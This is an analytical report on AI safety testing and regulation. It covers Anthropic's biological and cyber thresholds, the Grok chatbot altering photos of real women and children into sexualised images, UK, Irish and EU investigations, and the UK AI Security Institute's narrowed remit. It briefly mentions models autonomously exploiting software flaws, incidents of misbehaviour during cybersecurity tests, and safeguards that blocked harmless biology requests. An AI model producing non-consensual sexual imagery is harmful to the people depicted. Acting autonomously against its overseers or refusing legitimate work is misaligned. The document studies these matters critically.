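The study's other limits could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so a real attacker would have a harder time than the participants did. But the participants were not very good at getting help from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A more practised user might have learned more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

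Newer models have also come out since the trial, which took eight months from its first session to publication. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, only ten weeks apart, and a company could not keep up that pace if it waited for a trial like this before every release. The result is still a useful correction to the question sets, because models had been beating experts on them for some time while novices using the same models were failing in the laboratory.

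### Anthropic's verdicts on its newest models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic training make a known weapon. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

The summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card states that the model has CB-1 abilities. But in the detailed section, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident either way, and that it treats the model as having crossed the threshold as a precaution. That precaution is sensible under uncertainty, but the summary makes the tests sound more conclusive than they were.

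The verdict on CB-2 was no, held "with some uncertainty". To reach it, Anthropic used expert panels and question sets, and compared the model with 57 skilled human participants on a biology design task. It also asked five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

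That result is in tension with the verdict, since CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace specialists. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists largely closed the gap in this exercise, but bases its verdict on the model's weaknesses, such as a shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The verdict is defensible because the threshold also concerns world-leading specialists and the whole path from design to use. But a different company could have concluded from the same evidence that the model met the threshold.

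MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, highlights how much the verdict depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold in May 2026 to track the threat better. The introduction to its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the change. The revision may well be an improvement, but it makes earlier and later verdicts harder to compare.

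Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new card's results from a similar exercise. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what number would have led to the opposite decision, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

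Safeguards against misuse can also block harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and blocks many requests in biology and computer security, while Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer blocks, for vetted users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company still blocked work in virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. Presumably Anthropic had concluded that most of what it was blocking was harmless.

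### The Responsible Scaling Policy, version by version

Anthropic (2023) limited the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to catastrophes, such as those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When it announced the policy, Anthropic named two sources of such catastrophes: people who misuse a model, for instance to make bioweapons, and models that act destructively on their own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

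Cyberattacks had a more formal place early on than later. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, the document released with the Claude 3 models set specific limits for cyber ability, biology and a model's ability to copy itself.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, had binding thresholds only for CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. If a model crossed one, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. Cyberattacks moved to a list of abilities under "ongoing assessment", with no threshold. A model's ability to copy itself became a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. Persuasion appeared only in a footnote, where Anthropic said it did not yet understand the risk well enough to include it.

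The same version required Anthropic to make a convincing case, for each threshold, that it had not overlooked any serious way the harm could come about. This would push testers to consider an unusual route to a biological weapon, but not a harm that had no threshold.

It also required full testing every six months instead of every three. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when a deadline is easier to observe than quality. Anthropic admitted at the same time that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

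A small revision in March 2025 added a CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two. Another small revision in May narrowed the list of insiders the company's security had to be able to stop.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful companies pause and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published the same day, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. Four smaller updates between April and July led to version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

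| Harm | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold, now for research in other key fields too |
| Misaligned AI systems | Only as part of the AI research threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment | No threshold |
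| Persuasion | Left out, with a footnote | No threshold |

The thresholds in the right-hand column constrain Anthropic less than the earlier ones did. The biology threshold is the firmest, because the company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections whatever its competitors do.

### How Anthropic handled cyber ability

Cyberattacks thus went from having a formal limit, to being monitored, to having no threshold, in the same two years that models became good at them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave it to organisations that maintain important software so they could find and fix flaws first.

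Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that the decision was largely due to these cyber abilities and, in a footnote, that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The most drastic restriction Anthropic had placed on a model's release was therefore not required by its main safety policy.

Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, have basic biological protections, such as filters that screen conversations, because Anthropic treats the CB-1 threshold as crossed. Anthropic also chose to add a wider block on biology that could be used for good or harm, which CB-1 does not require, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

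The cyber safeguards come from a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic maintains to comply with Californian and European law. It has two tiers for cyber risk. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people for large operations. A model in the upper tier can run a whole operation alone and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, although the model had built working attacks on an old version of Firefox, with some of its defences removed, in 245 of 250 attempts. The company then chose "to deploy additional mitigations" because the results were so strong.

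Anthropic tested cyber ability thoroughly, noticed the danger and acted on it, even though its main policy had no cyber threshold. This suggests that a harm can still be examined without a threshold. Expertise probably mattered more than the policy did, because the company had skilled security staff who could see what the results meant.

A voluntary decision is a less reassuring way to govern releases. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, nobody could have shown that it had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. A voluntary decision also depends on who is in charge and how much money is at stake at the time. A cyber threshold would not have improved the testing in April, but it would have made it harder for Anthropic to reverse the decision quietly.

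Some problems also did not fit neatly into one category. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after companies disclosed incidents involving the behaviour of models during cybersecurity tests. The tests were designed to measure what a model could do for an attacker, but they also produced evidence about what models do on their own.

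### What fills a system card

Page counts give a rough measure of how a company divides its attention. The table below takes them from the contents lists of the two system cards. Each section runs from its first page to the page before the next section starts, including charts. "Everyday harms" covers harmful requests in ordinary conversation, child safety, mental health, bias and elections. The count leaves out summaries, automated research, the misuse of AI agents, the welfare of the models and general ability.

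| Harm category | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 13 pages | 16 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 14 |
| Misalignment | 91 | 52 |
| Everyday harms | 10 | 18 |

The September figures add up to 100, so they are also percentages. Biology takes up 16% of the pages and misalignment more than half. The page count does not show biological weapons crowding out other subjects at Anthropic.

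The April card has seven pages on cyber risk, the harm that kept the model from the public, and about twice as many on biology, though Anthropic also described the cyber results at length in a separate technical post. Everyday harms are in an appendix, reasonably, since few people would be chatting with the model. The September card has a full section on them again, including four pages on mental health with headings for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating. No heading in that card names emotional dependence.

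The boundaries between categories are debatable. Counting the 13 pages on the misuse and hijacking of agents under cyberattacks would almost double that category. Page counts are also a poor measure of effort, because a panel of biodefence experts may take weeks to produce one chart, while an automated test can produce several pages of results in an afternoon.

The difference in depth is clearer in the treatment of manipulation than in the totals. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run an online influence campaign, and the section on this takes up two pages. The score fell in the range that the company associates with its upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now score too well for the test to distinguish them and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the biology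 question sets have similar faults, and for biology Anthropic also had evidence from expert panels and team exercises.

### Is the concentration justified?

The severity of a biological attack is a good reason to test heavily for help with biological weapons. If a mistake could kill millions of people, several kinds of test are worth paying for even if each is weak. Moving the experts to other areas might not help either, since a virologist who tests Claude for weapons knowledge isn't trained to do a psychologist's work.

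Some of the methods are already used for other harms. Anthropic based its cyberattack filters on the ones it had developed for its biological safeguards. Randomised trials can be applied even more widely. Hong and colleagues cite trials of AI in education, software development and political persuasion, many of which produced results that people had not expected from the automated tests.

But a filter catches bad requests, and a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never make one. Uplift is also the wrong measure of this dependence, because the user isn't trying to do harm and the model isn't making them more capable of it.

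Deep testing in one category may also make the whole model look tested. In the Mythos Preview card, for example, Anthropic concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy that "catastrophic risks remain low", although it considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. These statements can both be true, because the first concerns the risks that the policy names. But that conclusion alone doesn't explain why the company was withholding the model. Anthropic gave its reasons openly a few lines away, so the card is less to blame than anyone who takes the conclusion as an assessment of the whole model.

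None of this requires less work on biology. A study using a tenth as much time as the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues could have 150 people talk to a chatbot for 15 hours each and compare them with a group that did something else. Fifteen hours may be too few for dependence to develop, and a university ethics board would have questions about a study that tried to produce it. Still, the study would be a start on examining dependence, which has no heading in the September card.

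## Grok's sexualised images and the limits of online safety law

AI companies rigorously test whether their models will help with biological weapons, because one failure could kill millions of people. At the end of 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly altered huge numbers of photographs of real women and children to undress them. This was a more ordinary kind of harm, and testing for it would have been easy. Within two months, British, Irish and EU authorities were investigating, each under a law that covered part of the problem.

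### What Grok did

People can use the chatbot Grok by addressing its account on X (formerly Twitter) in a public post, or by talking to it one-on-one in a standalone service.

JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* explains that X users could type a request under any photo and have Grok alter it realistically. The person in the photo did not have to agree. A request could be as short as "put her in a bikini", a phrase that *X marks the spot*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, uses as a name for the whole trend. Because Grok could reply in public, a single request often both created and published the image.

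Nobody has an exact count of Grok's sexualised images. The research group AI Forensics worked from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its sample, and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. The sample gives the share of such images but not their total number. "Minimal attire" is also a much wider category than illegal images, since some users may have requested legal content such as swimwear adverts.

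The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, estimated the number of sexualised images. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million of women on X in nine days, which is more than two a second. On 22 January the Center put the number at three million images of women and children in a matter of days, as LexisNexis reports. The two counts may cover different days and define "sexualised" differently, so subtracting one from the other does not give the number of images that showed children.

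Some of the images were plainly criminal. PoliticsHome reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which takes reports of child sexual abuse material, had found images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

In mid-January, X said that Grok's image tool would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). In Britain, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime, but making or requesting one became a crime only on 6 February. Read literally, X's promise may therefore not have covered a British user who made such an image of an adult in late January and kept it.

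A safety framework like OpenAI's would not have required anyone to look for this harm, because humiliating pictures fall far below its definition of severe harm. Yet the harm is about as easy to test for as an AI harm can be. A tester with photographs of 100 consenting colleagues could ask a model to undress each of them and count the refusals in a morning. Evaluators usually examine harms that are easy to test for, but a high severity threshold can exclude even these.

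### Why the Online Safety Act misses some chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It requires the services it covers to protect all users from illegal content and to protect under-18s from other harmful material, as Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of parliament. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act.

Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works, not on how much harm it can do. Ofcom (2026) sets out three tests, in a statement on the limits of its own powers:

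- Can people interact with other users on the service, or only with the chatbot?
- Does the chatbot search several websites or databases when it answers?
- Can it generate pornography?

The Act does not apply to a chatbot service if people can interact only with the chatbot and the chatbot cannot search the internet or generate pornography. If any of these conditions is not met, the Act applies to the service, but it does not cover everything the service produces. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with each other on the service.

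If a man uses an AI to undress a colleague in her holiday photo, the Act's requirements depend on where he does it.

| What the man does | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Asks Grok in a public post on X | X must have assessed the risk of illegal images, must limit it, and must quickly remove those it learns of |
| Uses a chatbot whose users can share images with each other | The same duties fall on the chatbot's provider |
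| Uses a standalone chatbot, and the image is pornographic | The provider must check that he is an adult |
| Uses a standalone chatbot, and the image is not pornographic | None |
| Saves the standalone chatbot's image and posts it on a forum | The forum has duties over illegal content, but the chatbot's provider gains none |

The duty in the third row does not fit the harm well. If the man is 42, he will pass an age check, so the check does not protect his colleague. If the AI generates an image of the colleague in a bikini, the image may not be pornographic, in which case the provider does not have to check his age.

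Ofcom has used these age-check rules against an AI company. Its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), opened on 15 January, concerns Joi.com, a generative AI service. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* adds that Ofcom is also examining whether Novi properly assessed if children were likely to use the site. Both questions are about who can see the pictures. The Garante's action against Replika also relied on a rule about access.

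The law draws the same distinction for text. The duties on search services can apply when a chatbot searches the web and repeats something illegal it found there, but they do not apply when it produces the same words from its training in a private conversation.

Because of these rules, Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, and was demanding answers from the company about the risks of its service. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, therefore goes too far in recording Ofcom's February statement as a finding that xAI was outside its jurisdiction.

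### What each authority could examine

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The regulator decides whether X took proper steps to assess the risk of illegal content, keep users from encountering it and take it down, but does not rule on individual images. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) notes that one question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. This could be the most important question in the case. The duty to assess illegal content had applied since March 2025, nine months before the images spread, and a decent assessment of a tool that edits any stranger's photo should have mentioned that people could use it to undress someone.

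Ofcom also planned its own tests of X and Grok. Its researchers were to run them in February and March using Ofcom's accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. X had already announced its changes by then, so the tests could check whether those changes worked but not how Grok had behaved at Christmas.

The investigation began with two sets of duties, on illegal content and on protecting children from legal but harmful content such as pornography. Examining both revealed that, under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their owner's age could still open age-restricted pornography on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that this fault was not directly related to the Grok complaints and that X fixed it at once. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the children's duties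 from the investigation, without making any finding on them, so that it could finish the illegal content part sooner. This was a reasonable way to run the case, but it also clearly shows how an investigation's scope can shrink while the mandate stays the same.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, could examine conduct that Ofcom could not. On 3 February it announced formal investigations into X and xAI, covering Grok's development as well as its use (ICO, 2026). Because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, the ICO can examine whether the companies used it lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images, whether or not anyone shared the result. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a sexualised image of a child who doesn't exist would probably fall outside its mandate,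 even though possessing such an image is a crime in Britain.

The ICO's investigation was still under way in October 2026. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had chosen 11 AI developers for routine supervision, and that ten of them made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because of the Grok investigation. As a side effect, the company under the most suspicion was the only one of the 11 without promised changes, at least for the time being.

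In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened what it called a large-scale inquiry into X. The commission is the lead authority for X's Irish company under the GDPR, so the dispute over jurisdiction that defeated the Italian fine against OpenAI should not arise. The inquiry is narrower than the British one because it covers only X's company and images that appeared on the X platform. The commission is examining, among other things, whether X carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people that the GDPR requires before a company starts risky processing of personal data.

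The European Commission used the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services. On 26 January, it announced that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced these risks before and after adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The duties come from Articles 34 and 35 of the Act (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). They are broad enough that a regulator can use them without finding a data field or a pornographic image. But they apply to X as a platform, so they don't cover a separate chatbot merely because it shares Grok's name.

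The Commission had been asking about Grok for months. In September 2025 it sent X a request for information that included questions about antisemitic posts Grok had made that summer, according to IT-Online. The request may have covered many other subjects, but regulators that learn about a product through its latest scandal tend to ask about that scandal.

| Authority | Law | Companies examined | Standalone Grok | Progress |
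|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X | Not for illegal images | Open in December 2026 |
| ICO | UK data protection law | X and xAI | Yes | Under way in October 2026 |
| Data Protection Commission | GDPR | X's Irish company | No | Opened in February 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | No | Opened in January 2026 |

California's Department of Justice also opened an investigation, as Macfarlanes notes. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, and French police raided X's Paris offices, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*.

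### The attempt to close the gap

The British government knew about the chatbot problem before the images spread. About three weeks earlier, on 3 December 2025, the technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. In 2026 Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act, which lets ministers bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act by regulation.

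On 8 December 2026, a year after the committee hearing, ministers opened a seven-week consultation on how they might use that power. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are consulting only on how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee.

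The proposal would close most of the loopholes open to the man with the holiday photo. The provider of a standalone chatbot would have to assess and reduce the risk that its service produces illegal content. Ofcom could investigate and impose fines of up to its usual maximum of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, as well as AI agents that act for a user, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the department responsible.

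The government's list covers child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, fraud, terrorist content, and material that encourages suicide or self-harm, all of which are already illegal. The proposal therefore extends well beyond the Grok scandal. It would cover a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself, a case that data protection law addresses only very indirectly.

The government's plan for standalone chatbots leaves out lawful harms. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, presented it as a relief for parents who worry about what a chatbot tells their child "behind a closed door". Most of the harmful things a chatbot could say to a child are legal. It might give a 13-year-old terrible advice about dieting, or agree with every suspicion she has about her friends. The plan doesn't cover emotional dependence either, although Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*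 (2026) had found two weeks earlier that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. The Online Safety Act gives social networks a second set of duties on legal material that harms children, but the government's announcement proposes no equivalent for standalone chatbots.

The planned ban on social media for under-16s seems unlikely to help here. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) quotes a minister who describes the ban as covering "user-to-user platforms" that let people post material and have an algorithm. A chatbot that talks to one child at a time doesn't fit that description, so the ban could repeat the gap that the consultation is trying to close.

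There is a decent case for limiting regulation to illegal content. Parliament has already defined the crimes, so Ofcom would not have to decide which lawful conversations are bad for people. Critics already say the Online Safety Act makes platforms remove too much and frightens people who run small, harmless forums. A duty to prevent "dependence", a much vaguer term than "illegal content", would invite the same complaints.

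A broader mandate also takes longer to implement. Supporters of the Act complain that Ofcom is slow, cautious and too narrow in its reading of the law. Smith replies that the law was always likely to take years because it required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents. Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, nearly four years after the Act passed. Each new category of service or harm would presumably require more guidance and consultation from the same staff.

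### Did the overlap work?

On the more hopeful view of the episode, Ofcom and the ICO covered gaps in each other's powers. The ICO could examine how standalone Grok made illegal images, which Ofcom could not, while Ofcom's powers were better suited than data protection law to policing a social network's takedowns. They announced their plans on the same day and said they were sharing information, so they avoided the outcome that Tirole fears, in which every agency assumes that another is responsible. X changed the tool about ten days after Ofcom first wrote to it, though bad publicity and ministers' threats may have mattered as much as any regulator's letter.

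The less hopeful view is that each authority received only part of the problem, and received it late. If Grok kept producing sexualised images of women at the estimated rate, each day of delay meant another 200,000 images. Ofcom's rules on illegal content had applied for nine months by then. *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's response to a freedom of information request, confirmed that Ofcom had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site, but it describes the legal bar as high and says it is unlikely to do this routinely. Nearly a year after the images appeared, Ofcom had still not reached a decision in its investigation.

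The second view is more accurate about timing, but it doesn't follow that narrow mandates were to blame. The 1.8 million images in the best-known estimate were on X, where Ofcom and the Commission both had the power to act and X already had duties to anticipate harm. If the British proposal had been law in 2025, the rules for those images would have been much the same. The harm fell within an existing mandate, but nobody checked the tool before launch or stopped it within a day. In September, Ofcom (2026) was still warning platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

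Ofcom's mandate did have a gap for the standalone service, and the ICO's investigation fills only part of it. Outsiders also know least about what happened on that service, because researchers can sample public posts but not images that a user makes and doesn't share. A woman may never find out that someone used it on her photo, so a regulator that waits for her complaint may not learn of it either.

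## The British and American AI institutes and their turn to security

Ofcom and the other authorities investigating Grok can fine a company, but they rarely see a product before the public does. Companies let the UK's AI Security Institute test their newest models before release, but it cannot block a release. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a mandate that covered most of the harms people attributed to advanced AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States replaced its own institute that June.

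### The remit of 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for the first evaluations:

- Help for people who want to do harm, for example with cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, or disinformation
- Effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers and discrimination
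- The strength of a system's safeguards and security
- Loss of control, for instance because a system deceives its operators or copies itself

The department expected this list to grow. It also said the institute was not a regulator, would never certify a system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions.

The plan covered bias from the start. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the government's AI Safety Summit that month, told MPs a week later that unacceptable bias in an AI system was "a safety risk" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He reasoned that AI would soon be part of most social and economic processes, so safety had to include social harms as well as catastrophes. He conceded that many of these harms already existed and that AI would make them worse.

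The British institute's mandate rested on policy papers and speeches rather than an Act of Parliament, so a minister could change it with a press release.

### A bias test, and then fewer mentions of bias

The institute tested for bias early on. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a chatbot, playing a friend, recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations and kept the rest the same. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

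That is a large difference, and the test is cheap, clear and easy to repeat. It also concerns something that could affect a person's lifetime earnings. The institute presented its summit work as a demonstration for policymakers rather than robust research, and one profile isn't enough to show how biased the model was in general. But the test makes it hard to argue that the institute dropped bias because nobody could measure it.

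The same document already had a shorter list of priorities. The institute had narrowed its work on misuse to cyberattacks and to chemistry and biology, and its work on societal effects was to concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI changes what people believe. An October 2024 post on the AI Security Institute's website still listed societal impacts as a priority, with the manipulation of people's beliefs and whether AI advice is safe and beneficial as examples. Bias had therefore become a lower priority before a minister removed it from the institute's mandate.

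### The change of name

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the government took too narrow a view of AI safety and had exaggerated "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence". ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that the committee wanted more attention to cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee also worried that fear of a remote disaster would lead to rules that protected the largest AI companies from competition.

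A year later, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. The list includes two of the Lords committee's four concerns by name, but not disinformation.

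Kyle gave several reasons that don't fit together perfectly. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that models had become markedly better at tasks relevant to national security over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. Those are reasons to change priorities, but in a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also maintained that it had focused on security from the start.

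The think tank ITIF (2025), which wanted the institute to promote the use of AI instead, agreed that it had always worked mainly on extreme risks. That is mostly true of the staff's work but not of the mandate, because the 2023 paper repeatedly named bias and discrimination.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the scope of its AI institute. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and that it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan for them. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK as reason to expect the public to turn against AI.

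The scandals support Birtwistle's case less than they appear to. The institute tests the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Dutch tax authority's risk model was not one of them, so the institute would probably never have examined it even with bias in its mandate. The career advice test is better evidence because the bias was in the kind of model the institute tests every month.

### What the institute published before and after

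The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 blog posts from February 2024 to October 2026, 25 published before the Munich announcement and 72 after it. The table sorts them by the main subject of each title and summary. It leaves out the institute's research papers, which are listed separately.

| Main subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2 | 18 |
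| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Persuasion and other influence on people | 1 | 4 |
| Wider effects on society | 1 | 4 |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, partnerships, or several harms at once | 18 | 26 |

Bias has a zero in both columns. The career advice test is missing from the first column because the institute published it inside a general post about its approach. The institute therefore had hardly any work on bias left for the new mandate to end. But the mandate made a return to the subject less likely, because staff who proposed another bias test would now be asking to work on something the minister had publicly ruled out.

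The new mandate's effect is clearest in the crime row, which went from zero to three posts after the government created a crime team. Cyber posts also rose, but models became far better at hacking in those years, and the institute would surely have noticed that even if it had kept its old name.

The institute kept publishing on persuasion and wider social effects, which together account for 8% of the posts before the change and 11% after it. The earlier figure represents only two posts, so the comparison is unreliable. Biology is almost certainly underrepresented because the institute keeps most of that work secret. A few posts could also go in a different row, but loss of control would remain at the top of the second column under any reasonable sorting.

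The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* predicted that the institute would limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as a terrorist or a fraudster. This turned out to be wrong, although it was a natural reading of the press release. Loss of control has no perpetrator in the usual sense, and Kyle's letter had already mentioned that danger might come "from the models themselves".

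### Persuasion and emotional dependence

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) covers six areas of risk. Four are cyberattacks, science that could be used for weapons, crime and autonomous systems. The fifth, human influence, includes persuasion, deception and the one-sided emotional bonds people form with chatbots. The sixth, societal resilience, was new that year and concerns what happens when many people and businesses come to rely on AI.

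Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* listed emotional dependence as one of four priorities for the societal resilience team, along with overreliance on AI in critical decisions, fraud, and instability in financial markets. So the institute was working on emotional dependence while OpenAI still had no release test for it. Its staff have since published research on how chatbots persuade people, whether chatbots misinform voters, how the wording of a question affects how much a chatbot flatters the user, and whether an AI says that it is an AI when a user asks.

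The research agenda also includes a plan to study whether AI advice about health, relationships or careers improves or harms the wellbeing of the people who ask for it. The agenda doesn't mention a comparison between rich and poor users like the one in the 2024 test, though a researcher could easily add one.

This work broadens coverage, but the institute can only publish its findings or pass them on, and the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom little power over a standalone chatbot that produces only lawful content. As a result, no British regulator seems to be responsible for emotional dependence, even though a government body studies it.

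### Is bias a safety matter?

People on both sides of this dispute accept that biased AI can hurt people. They disagree about whether "safety" should cover every serious harm or only severe and sudden ones, which is largely a disagreement about a word. They also disagree about who else would work on the harms left out, and this has practical consequences.

Kyle answered that his own department would deal with bias. He cited its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds technical and social remedies for discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, or ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy. Neither replaces what the institute could have done. The government launched the challenge in October 2023, before the institute existed, as a grant competition worth up to £400,000. The grants paid for building remedies and did not fund anyone to test each new model.

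In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act against an employer whose software rejects women unfairly, and the Information Commissioner's Office can examine how the software uses personal data. Bias in a particular decision is therefore the responsibility of regulators other than the AI institute. Companies test their general-purpose models for bias before release, as Anthropic does in its system cards, but no public body has clear instructions to check their results.

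A good argument for leaving bias out is that the institute should do what nobody else can. According to the 2023 paper, only governments can test for threats to national security, because the tests require secret knowledge. A university, by contrast, could run the career-advice experiment on 50 models without a security clearance. A specialist institute is also probably better at its main job, as the economic case for focused missions would predict.

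But the institute, unlike a university, does not have to wait until the model is public. Its team that runs persuasion studies with human volunteers already has most of the skills needed to test for bias, so adding bias tests would take far less work than starting from nothing.

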